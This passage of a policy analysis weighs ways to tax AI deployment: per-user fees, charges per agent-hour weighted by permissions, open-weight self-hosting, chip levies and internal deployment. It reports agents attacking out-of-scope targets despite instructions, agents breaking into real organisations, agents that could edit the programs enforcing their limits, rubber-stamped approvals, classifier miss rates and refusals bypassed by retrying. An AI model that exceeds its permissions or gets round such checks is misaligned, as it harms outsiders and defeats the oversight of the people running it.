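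The companies got no immediate refund. The EU General Court kept the fees in force until the Commission corrected the procedure, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. In November 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the Commission had appealed. At the end of March 2026, both appeals were still pending, so the 12 months had not begun. By then, companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando had brought 11 cases over three years' fees. All the companies had nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time. In November 2026, Legal 500 noted that the Commission had not yet adopted a delegated act on how to count users.

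If a fee of about 5 cents per user can cause this much litigation, companies would probably fight a much larger AI tax even harder. The European fee is also easier to defend than a fixed tax per user, because it divides up a set cost. If every platform reported half its users, nobody's fee would change, but if only one did, the others would pay more and have a reason to complain. Under a fixed tax of €1 per user, a company that halved its reported count would halve its bill without raising its competitors' bills.

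A tax would also need more precise figures than a threshold does. The stock-photo site Pexels, for example, states only that it had fewer than 45 million monthly EU users in the first half of 2026, and that nobody should use the information for other purposes. This shows that the site is below the threshold, but a tax office could not calculate a bill from it.

### How companies and users would respond

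The European fee is too small to show how people would react to a large charge per user, but some likely responses are easy to work out. Suppose an AI tax is $2 per active user per month.

A tax on each user could weaken a safeguard without reducing use if it led people to share accounts. Five colleagues who shared one account would save $8 a month between them, but their requests would all appear to come from one user, so the provider would find it harder to notice if one of them started asking for help with an attack.

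Companies could also lower their tax by selling through resellers. If the tax counted only a developer's direct customers, a reseller with a million users would count as one customer, taxed at $2 a month. Making each reseller report its own users would close that gap, but Röttger and colleagues would exempt small providers from reporting, with a threshold probably in the thousands of users. If the threshold were 5,000, a reseller could divide its million users among 250 companies with 4,000 each, and none of them would have to report. To prevent this, officials would need to treat companies under common control as one.

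A tax on users would harm free services first. If a free user brings in 50 cents a month from advertising and costs 20 cents to serve, a tax of $2 a month would turn the provider's 30-cent profit into a loss of $1.70. The provider would probably start charging or close the free service, and people who ask a couple of harmless questions a month would lose access. A tax could exempt anyone who sends fewer than, say, 20 requests a month, but providers would then have a reason to limit free accounts to 19 requests.

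The tax would also favour companies with a few heavy users. Suppose one company has a million customers who each use 100,000 tokens a month, and another has 1,000 customers who each use 100 million. They sell the same number of tokens, but the first owes $2 million a month and the second $2,000. Only the second company's customers use enough tokens for long hacking attempts like those in AISI's tests. Officials could charge heavy users more, but they would then have to measure tokens or computation as well, which would remove much of the simplicity of counting users.

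## The autonomy granted to agents as a base

Of the three customers in the first section, the bank would pay the most under a tax on granted autonomy, because its agent can work overnight on the payment system with administrator passwords. The tax office would have to turn those permissions into a number to set the charge.

### How an agent works

A model only produces outputs such as text. An agent is a model inside a program that acts on those outputs. When a shopper asks a retailer's agent for a refund, the program sends the model its instructions, the shopper's message and a list of tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The model outputs a request to use a tool. If the retailer's settings allow it, the program carries out the request using a credential (a password or key that opens one of the retailer's accounts). It then adds the result to the model's input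 and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, the program reaches a limit on steps or spending, or a person stops it.

An agent's permissions are therefore set in the surrounding program and in the accounts its credentials give it access to, not in the model. Both leave records that a tax office could inspect, such as settings files and access logs. But the business that runs the agent holds most of these records, while the model provider may see only a stream of requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably tell which of a customer's API requests belong to the same agent session. The tax would usually have to be collected from deploying businesses, which far outnumber model providers.

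### Five parts of a permission

Officials could record at least five things about what a business lets an agent do. The table shows these, with invented details for the retailer and the bank.

| Part | What officials could record | Retailer's agent | Bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Which systems it can read, and which it can change | Reads orders, issues refunds | Reads and changes the payment system |
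| Spending authority | The most it can spend per action and per day | $20 per refund, no daily limit | Whatever the administrator account allows |
| Reversibility | Which actions someone can undo, and how quickly | The retailer can reverse a refund within days | Nobody can recall some transfers |
| Running time | The longest it can run without a person's approval | One conversation | Eight hours |
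| Other agents | How many it can start, and with which permissions | None | Up to 50, each with the same passwords |

NIST, the US standards agency, lists similar ways to classify agents' tools, including by whether a tool can write as well as read, by how severe the possible harms are, and by how far the agent can use it without a person stepping in.

An agent's permissions should be scored together, not separately and then added up, because the risk depends on how they combine. An agent that can read customers' records and send emails can leak the whole database. It would be unlikely to leak the records if it couldn't send anything out, and it would have nothing to leak if it couldn't read private data.

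*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) evaluated 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. It found a growing shift towards tools that act directly on digital systems, according to Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage*. These figures describe the tools available, not the permissions that businesses have granted.

### Scales of autonomy

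Researchers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, uses a newer scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It has five levels, named after the role that remains for the user:

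1. **Operator:** the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

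A tax law would need to use these names carefully, because an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses two of them differently. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, that scale also includes "consultant" and "collaborator", but as roles for the AI and in the opposite order.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and tools. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that does sums in the background has high autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator. This distinction is useful to designers, but a tax based only on their five autonomy levels would charge the calculator agent more than one that holds a bank's passwords and occasionally asks for a signature.

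*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. An AI adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them. A tax on permissions should be based more on autonomy and efficacy, because goal complexity and generality mostly describe what an agent is able to do, not what it is allowed to do.

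They score efficacy from 0 to 5, based on how much the agent can change and where it works. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it handles physical objects itself. The bank's agent fits none of these settings well, because it moves real money directly but handles no physical objects.

The scores also give only a rank order. If a tax used them directly as weights, the hourly tax on an agent in full control of critical infrastructure (5) would be five times that on a limited agent in a simulation (1). If each step up the scale multiplied the tax by ten, it would be 10,000 times as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as heuristics that need refining for particular uses, so the scores are not a basis for choosing between these weightings.

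A tax would also need a rule for what counts as an agent. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, requires an agent to have write access and be able to use tools at least three times without help, among other things. A similar rule would exempt a chatbot that only answers questions.

### What users grant in practice

The best data on permissions in use come from a February 2026 study by Anthropic. It examined sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

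Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Even these turns were much shorter than the tasks that METR's tests suggest such models can handle, though METR measures what models can do rather than how much autonomy users grant them.

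Among the other companies' agents, 80 per cent of tool calls seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

Claude made these judgments, and when Anthropic checked them, it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 73 per cent is therefore best read as a maximum. The data cover one provider, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic often couldn't distinguish real work from tests. A customer might also have reviewed the agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

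The most useful result for designing a tax is that risk and autonomy often diverged. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 on each. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks that a computer system was working scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. A tax on the hours agents work without approval would fall mainly on the routine checks.

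The study is also already dated. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so that a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. A tax on hours without human approval would have risen sharply that month because one company changed a default.

### A charge per agent-hour

A charge that covers both running time and permissions could take this form:

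tax = rate × hours the agent runs × permission weight

If an agent starts others, their hours count too. The table uses an illustrative rate of 10 cents per weighted hour.

| Agent | Hours | Weight | Weighted hours | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Payments without supervision | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Editing code in a test copy | 20 | 5 | 100 | $10 |

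The search agent and the payment agent owe the same tax, which is correct only if an hour of unsupervised payments does 100 times as much expected harm to outsiders as an hour of searching. If it does 1,000 times as much, the payment agent should owe $1,000.

The 20 hours in the last row are the average time Claude Code users spend with the tool each week, according to Anthropic, though the agent isn't running for all of it. At a weight of 100, a user whose agent did run for 20 hours would owe $200 a week, so officials couldn't simply assign high weights to be safe.

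Incident records would be the best evidence for the weights, but the ratio between two rates is harder to estimate than either rate. If officials had records of 100 search incidents and four payment incidents, the statistical error in the ratio would be about √(1/100 + 1/4), or 51 per cent. If they estimated a weight at 100, the true value could easily be 50 or 150, and valuing the damage would add more uncertainty.

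Spending limits are firmer evidence because they cap the direct loss. The retailer's agent can refund only $20 at a time, but if a trick worked in every conversation, the retailer could still lose $2 million across 100,000 shoppers in a day, so a daily limit matters more. The retailer would bear that loss itself, however, so it shouldn't count towards a corrective tax. If the agent could charge customers' cards, the same limit would cap a loss to outsiders and should affect the weight. Many security ratings don't make this distinction because they are designed to protect the business that uses them.

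A tax on the hours an agent runs would fall if the agent worked faster. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so an agent that spent all its time generating text would owe 60 per cent less for the same actions. Officials could count tool calls instead, but a single call can run a program that makes thousands of changes.

### When an agent exceeds its permissions

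Permissions limit the damage only if something enforces them. Exercised autonomy, what the agent in fact does without approval, can go well beyond what the business granted. The expected harm from an hour of running is roughly:

harm per hour = g + p × x

An agent's expected harm per hour is g + px, where g is the expected harm from actions within its permissions, p is the chance that it exceeds them during that hour, and x is the damage if it does. A weight based on the agent's permission settings covers only g. Suppose g is 10 cents for a search agent, and there is a one-in-100,000 chance each hour that it breaks into another company's network and does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is then $10.10 an hour, about 99 per cent of it from actions nobody permitted. If the agent's permissions give it a weight of 1, its weight should be about 101.

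AISI found that, in simulations with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). A tax based on written permissions would charge the same for both models. The rates may differ outside a simulation, but developers' own agents have also broken into real organisations during tests this year.

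It isn't always clear what an operator has granted, either. OpenAI reports that in another AISI test, agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it.

Officials could deal with part of this problem by taxing what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions. The retailer, for example, could impose its $20 refund limit by telling the model not to exceed it, by setting the surrounding program to reject larger refunds, or by having the payment company refuse them. The model can disregard the instruction, and it can get around the program's limit if it is able to edit the program. To get around the payment company's refusal, it would have to break into another company's system. The retailer should therefore get little or no tax reduction for the instruction and the largest one for the payment company's refusal.

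Some risk would remain because an agent might still get past a technical barrier. The weight could also depend on how often the model leaves its permitted scope in independent tests. Charging for each recorded violation would be worse, since a business could lower its bill by keeping fewer logs, just as a provider could under a tax on detected misuse.

A tax on granted autonomy covers deliberate misuse less well. It misses the lone criminal, who needs only a model's text output, and an attacker who does run an agent is unlikely to report its permissions.

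### Approvals that nobody reads

Honest businesses would also look for ways to pay less. Suppose the weight for payments is 100 without human approval and 10 with it, and that this difference saves $9 in tax per agent-hour. An employee who earns $30 an hour and clicks "approve" for ten agents costs $3 per agent-hour. The business therefore saves $6 per agent-hour, even if the employee approves payments without reading them.

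Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem and worry that a misaligned agent could exploit it to win approval for risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that it is common. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing programming work. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

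Under the weights above, auto mode would count as running without human approval and owe ten times as much as the employee who clicks to approve actions, although it caught far more dangerous actions. Officials could instead base the reduction on the share of dangerous actions that a review catches. If an hour of unreviewed payments is taxed at $10, review by a person like the average tester would reduce the tax to $8.64, and review by the classifier would reduce it to $1.10. Inspectors could measure this share by inserting fake dangerous requests into a business's normal work, much as the experiment did.

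Those figures are too generous to build into a tax. They come from the company that sells auto mode, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. The classifier did less well against deliberate attacks. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

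People may also pay more attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but a tax that gave credit only for requiring approval of each action would encourage less attentive review. Anthropic gives a similar reason for opposing such a requirement. It has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but its data support the point.

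### Narrow names and divided tasks

A permission can also be broader than its name suggests. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking. A Python program can delete files, copy data or start other programs, so Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to letting the agent run any command, even though each appears to allow only one tool. Only 5 per cent of users had explicitly allowed every command. A tax office that relied on the names of permissions would put the 43 per cent in too low a band.

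Businesses could also lower their tax by dividing permissions among several agents. Suppose reading customer records has a weight of 10, sending messages outside the company has a weight of 10, and the two together have a weight of 100 because they make a leak possible. A business would owe $100 for running one agent with both permissions for ten hours, but only $20 for running two agents with one permission each for the same time. If the first agent can pass records to the second, the two can leak the same data. Officials would have to treat agents that can exchange information as one agent. Dividing the hours wouldn't lower the tax, since a business owes as much for ten agents running for one hour each as for one agent running for ten.

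An approval might come from another agent. Feng and colleagues define a user as a person or an AI system, which suits descriptions of how groups of agents work together. A tax law that copied this definition would let a business lower its tax bill by having one agent approve another's payments, with no test of whether the second agent ever refuses.

### A reason to grant less

The strongest argument for this base is that it rewards least privilege, a well-established security practice that gives each person or program only the access it needs for its job. Many businesses ignore this practice because broad access is easier to set up and outsiders bear part of the risk.

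Suppose the retailer gives its agent an administrator account, with a weight of 50, and runs it all year. At 10 cents per weighted hour, the tax on 8,760 hours would be $43,800. An account that can only look up orders and issue small refunds might have a weight of 2, which would reduce the tax to $1,752. The retailer would save about $42,000 a year by narrowing the agent's access, and shoppers would notice no difference.

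The same incentive can do harm if a permission protects other people. An agent that installs security updates needs to change live systems, and Claude gave this work a fairly high risk score of 3.6. If a business withdrew that permission to lower its tax, its customers might be exposed for longer. The weight should reflect both the harm the agent might do and the harm it prevents to outsiders.

No published proposal appears to tax agents according to their permissions. *Navigating the future of work* (Ahn, 2024) proposes a tax on companies that deploy AI and robots capable of autonomous decision-making, but its aim is to support displaced workers and make companies think harder about automation. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes tax as a supplement to regulating the harmful effects of autonomous AI. In an interview with Michigan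 Law, Avi-Yonah distinguishes a tax on the AI itself from a tax on its corporate owner, and his examples of harm include defamation and copyright infringement.

Feng and colleagues propose a form of licence called an "autonomy certificate". An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest of their five autonomy levels at which it may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing either. A tax office could base the charge on the certified maximum, combined with a weight for the agent's access, and wouldn't have to track every change in settings below that maximum.

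The proposed test would need some changes before it could be used for tax. It starts by giving the agent no help from a user, adds help until the agent succeeds at its tasks, and sets the autonomy level by how much help was needed. An unreliable agent that never asks permission could fail without help and get a low rating, even though it acts on its own throughout. The business running it would then pay less tax than one with a more reliable agent. Testers would have to record which actions the agent took without asking, whether or not it finished the job.

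## Open-weight models run outside metered services

Every tax base discussed so far depends on company records, either a provider's counts of tokens and users or a business's logs of its agent's permissions. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can copy the model and run it without creating those records. How much a deployment tax could still collect depends on where people run the model.

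### Five places to run one model

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples replaces the closed model behind its refund agent with an open-weight one. If it buys access from a commercial host, little changes for the tax office. The host already counts tokens to bill the retailer, so it could also pay the tax, even if the model's developer knows nothing about the sale.

The retailer could instead rent a server by the hour and install the model itself. The rental firm would bill for computing time, not tokens, so it could pay a tax on hours. Some rental firms also know which models their customers run. Runpod, which rents out AI chips, has published rankings of these models based on logs from over 500,000 developers, according to daily.dev.

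If the retailer runs the model on machines it owns, only the retailer can count the tokens. It would have to declare its use, and an auditor could compare the declaration with its chip purchases and power bills. That might work for a large company that already has auditors, but it would hardly be worth the trouble for a ten-person firm with two graphics cards.

When a model runs on a laptop or phone, there may be nothing to audit, and the only sale left to tax is that of the device. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the same machine by default, according to TechInformed.

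The retailer could also buy tokens from a host abroad. A government can make foreign sellers register, as many do for value-added tax on digital services, or make business customers declare what they buy. An honest retailer would probably comply, but neither rule would catch someone who pays an unregistered host in cryptocurrency.

### How far behind the open models are

This would matter much less for catastrophic risk if open models were years behind closed ones, but Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the closed frontier between January and late May 2026, as measured by Epoch's index of general capability. For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open one, meaning that the open model had at least a 5 per cent chance of being ahead. The lag would be six months if the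 open model had to have the higher score outright.

Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

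AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking, so its lag there is longer than the four-to-seven-month range.

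AISI's estimate covers only hacking, on networks without active defenders, and does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. The open models may also be slightly more capable than they looked, because AISI made no special effort to get their best performance. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

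A lag measured in months doesn't show whether a model is safe. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Models that run on home hardware are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. That finding is now over a year old, and it concerns benchmark scores, not long tasks on ordinary hardware. The main limit is model size. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, takes up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and fits on a good gaming card. Compressed the same way, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 would take up nearly 120 gigabytes.

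The speed of home computers is only a weak limit on unmetered use. If a home computer processed 1,000 tokens a second, it would need about 28 hours for 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for a run on "The Last Ones". At 500 watts, that would use 14 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars of electricity, too little for an inspector to notice on a household bill. A model small enough to run at that speed on a home computer would probably fail at the attack today, but one released next year might succeed.

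### How much use is at stake

The usage figures come from very different populations. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes traffic on a gateway, a service that lets companies send requests to many models through one account. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) follows the same gateway into August, and Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* covers a rival service. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports spending data from Ramp. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an internet scan for computers running Ollama.

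| Source | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July 2026 | Open-weight models had 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending | All but four open-weight developers, and use outside the gateway |
| Constellation Research, 22 August 2026 | 62 per cent of tokens on the same gateway | Typical days: the share over the latest two months was about half |
| Asplund, mid-2026 | Chinese open models had over 50 per cent of OpenRouter use | Use outside OpenRouter |
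| Fortune, July 2026 | 6.1 per cent of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid a platform that serves open models | How much they used, and firms that run models themselves |
| SlashData, May 2026 | 79 per cent of 1,494 developers adding AI to their software used open models | Volume; only 51 per cent of those users ran them in production |
| SentinelLABS, over 293 days | 175,108 computers in 130 countries | Computers with Ollama's default settings, and how much each one was used |

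The gap in a deployment tax is use that doesn't pass through any gateway, and most of these figures don't measure it. A token that passes through Vercel or OpenRouter already appears in somebody's billing records, so a government could tax it as easily as a token from a closed model. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters run on home graphics cards and even ordinary processors, and that OpenRouter's data doesn't include this use. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many tokens it amounts to.

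The scan comes closest, and some of its findings are worrying. According to The Hacker News (2026), nearly half of the computers let their models call tools, so they could take actions as well as answer questions.

### Why the gap matters more for risk than for revenue

A finance ministry could tolerate the lost revenue. In Vercel's figures for July, exempting all open-weight models would have cut receipts from the gateway by 8.6 per cent under a tax on revenue and by 36 per cent under a fixed levy per token. The difference is a good reason to tax revenue rather than tokens, but either tax would still have raised most of the money.

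The lost share of risk could be much larger, because untaxed uses also escape the safeguards. AISI points out that once weights are public, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban customers or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals of its hacking tasks without doing this, by trying again a few times.

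Suppose a metered service has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. Each attacker makes one attempt, and the service's safeguards stop 80 per cent of them, so 20 succeed. A tax then drives 1 per cent of customers to self-hosted models, including half the attackers. Revenue falls by about 1 per cent. If nothing blocks attacks on self-hosted models, successful attacks rise from 20 to 60. Even if the open model is too old to carry out half of these self-hosted attacks, 35 attacks succeed in total.

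A tax probably wouldn't drive away half the attackers through price alone, since most of them care little about a few dollars. But a tax office that checks token counts needs records of who bought what, and those records give evasive users another reason to leave metered services. The attackers with the most to fear from monitoring may have left already, in which case the tax doesn't make the problem worse, but it can't reach them either.

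Price matters more for scams and other mass misuse with thin margins. A 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Cuban's levy of 50 cents per million tokens could raise the cost of the Opus run to $135. If the levy also covered open models on commercial hosts, the V4-Pro run would cost about $51, which would give anyone with a suitable machine a strong reason to run the model on it instead.

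Some evidence suggests that most customers wouldn't move. The investor Tunguz (2025) analyzed OpenRouter's data and found that even drastic price differences didn't fully shift demand, and that mainly cost-sensitive users went to open models. His analysis predates GLM-5.2. Vercel says changing models on its gateway takes one line of code, and in July three-quarters of its larger customers changed at least a tenth of their model mix. Moving to one's own hardware takes much more work than changing models on a gateway.

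### The case for leaving self-hosted models alone

Most people who run their own models have ordinary reasons. A clinic can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. Fortune mentions businesses that want to adapt a model to their work, pay less, and be sure nobody uses their data to train a competing product. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that users can audit and modify these models and control how they run. Researchers also need the weights, including AISI's team that studies model transparency.

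Open models also put pressure on prices. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July, entirely because customers chose cheaper models. The effect is weaker at the top of the market, where Anthropic charged 4.4 times the other labs' average price and still took 65 per cent of the spending.

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

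Only the benefits to other people, such as patients' privacy, published research and lower prices for everyone, justify a lower corrective tax. A company that saves money by hosting its own model already takes the saving into account, so the saving is no reason to tax it less. For the average self-hosted model, those benefits to others may well outweigh the expected harm.

### What the existing proposals do

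According to Digital Today, Cuban's plan would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation. Exempting personal devices is sensible, since nobody could collect the tax on them. But exempting all open models would mean not taxing tokens that commercial hosts already count, and would reward customers for moving to models with weaker safeguards.

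Under H.R. 10044, as Rep. Greg Casar describes it, the company that deploys an open-weight model would instead pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That suits a bill about lost jobs, but it has little to do with risk. The retailer would pay if its agent replaced staff, while the bank could give an open model the passwords to its payment system and pay nothing, provided it kept all its employees. A criminal would also owe nothing, having no workforce to reduce.

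Even for its own purpose, the clause would be hard to enforce because officials would have to prove why a company installed a model. A firm that quietly stopped hiring could say it was only trying to improve its service. The tax might also be tiny. If officials valued self-hosted tokens at DeepSeek's prices, the tax on a 100-million-token run would be about 2 cents at the bill's starting rate of 2 per cent.

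Irwin and colleagues take evasion more seriously. They consider a company that avoids the tax by hosting open models out of regulators' sight, and suggest looking for it through its hardware. Following Sastry and colleagues, they suggest that governments keep an international register of advanced chips, and that the chips might one day report how their owners use them. They present this as a research agenda, which includes studying whether such a register is feasible. The register could help find a company with a room full of servers, but it would leave out most home computers.

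Extending the tax to home computers would lead to the surveillance that Palmer Luckey warns about. In discussing Cuban's plan, he said the government would "build infrastructure to track all AI usage" and punish people who failed to report theirs. Cuban's exemption for personal devices largely answers this objection, but a risk tax without such an exemption would still face it.

### Charging hosts or releases

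A charge on hosts would cover more of the danger than might be expected from the number of places a model can run, because the most capable open models are too big for most home computers. Many users, attackers included, will therefore rent the hardware. Hosts can also screen requests, check customers' identities and close accounts, which restores some of the control the developer gave up by publishing the weights. A lower rate for hosts that did this well, as in the earlier monitoring example, would encourage them to add safeguards that the model no longer has. Firms that only rent out servers can't see the requests, so they could earn a discount for identity checks but not for screening.

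Only the developer can prevent this problem entirely, by not publishing the weights. The one-off release charge discussed earlier would apply to the developer while it still has that choice. Charging for each download would be pointless, since anyone who downloads the weights can make any number of copies.

The right amount depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway, the release only brings the harm forward:

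release charge = expected harm per month × months until an equivalent open model

Suppose a new open model would cause $3 million of expected harm a month, net of its benefits to outsiders, and a rival would publish an equivalent one in four months. The charge should be $12 million. Waiting two weeks would save the developer $1.5 million and give defenders more time to fix their systems. Developers do sometimes wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The second developer to reach the same level should pay almost nothing, and the developer of a small model that adds no dangerous ability should pay nothing.

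Under this formula, if five developers are about to publish similar models, each can argue that the others would have done so within days. Together they then pay very little for a harm that would not have happened if all five had held back. A flat charge for every model above some level of tested capability would avoid this, but it would overcharge developers who publish later.

Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. Both models in AISI's hacking study came from Chinese companies. Britain or the US could collect a release charge from those companies only if they sold something there, while the weights would be available everywhere. American developers would owe the full charge, and some would keep their models closed to avoid it. Their customers would then use metered services with safeguards, but anyone who wanted open weights would depend more on Chinese models.

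### Taxing the chip, and what blank discs show

The remaining option is to tax the hardware. A chip levy requires no record of what anyone runs, and it would cover self-hosted models as long as their owners bought the chips domestically.

Copyright law has included this kind of charge since 1965, when West Germany began charging for recording equipment because songwriters couldn't count the recordings people made at home. Many other countries followed, and charged for blank tapes, discs and later phones. The manufacturer or importer usually pays the levy and adds it to the price, and the money goes to rights holders. Canada's levy on a recordable CD reached 29 cents, whether the buyer used the disc to copy an album or to store family photographs or business accounts.

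Business buyers objected. In 2010, in a case about Padawan, a Spanish seller of discs and music players, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not charge the levy indiscriminately, including on equipment clearly meant for purposes other than private copying. Countries could still assume, without evidence, that private individuals made copies. In a 2013 case involving Amazon, the court accepted that a country might charge every buyer first and refund those who shouldn't have paid, if practical difficulties justified this and the refunds worked. But a refund is worth claiming only if it exceeds the cost of the paperwork, so small buyers tend to lose out.

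The levies did not keep up with technology. Canadian courts refused to extend the levy to digital music players, and its base shrank as people stopped buying discs.

A levy on AI chips would have the same problems. A levy on data-centre chips alone would miss models run on laptops, and extending it to graphics cards would charge gamers and film editors for risks that attackers create. If a million people each bought a $1,000 card and 100 of them were attackers, a 5 per cent levy would raise $50 million, of which the attackers would pay $5,000. Light users would also pay the most per hour of use. On a $30,000 data-centre chip that lasts five years, the same levy would be about 3.4 cents an hour if the chip ran constantly, and 34 cents if it ran a tenth of the time.

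Overcharging harmless buyers may be tolerable when the aim is compensation. Songwriters need a reasonable total and care less about who pays it. A chip levy could similarly raise money for victims of AI misuse. But it is a very weak way to change behaviour, because once someone has bought the chip, they owe no more tax for running a dangerous model on it than for leaving it switched off.

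## AI used inside the companies that develop it

A levy on data-centre chips would at least cover AI developers' internal use of their own models, which happens on a huge scale. A tax on sales or outside users misses this use because there is no customer, and often the model never becomes a product.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. These systems may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental code and start training runs, so many would carry a high permission weight under a tax on granted autonomy.

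Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, said it uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data, automate evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. Models also do a lot of work during reinforcement learning, when they attempt tasks whose results nobody buys.

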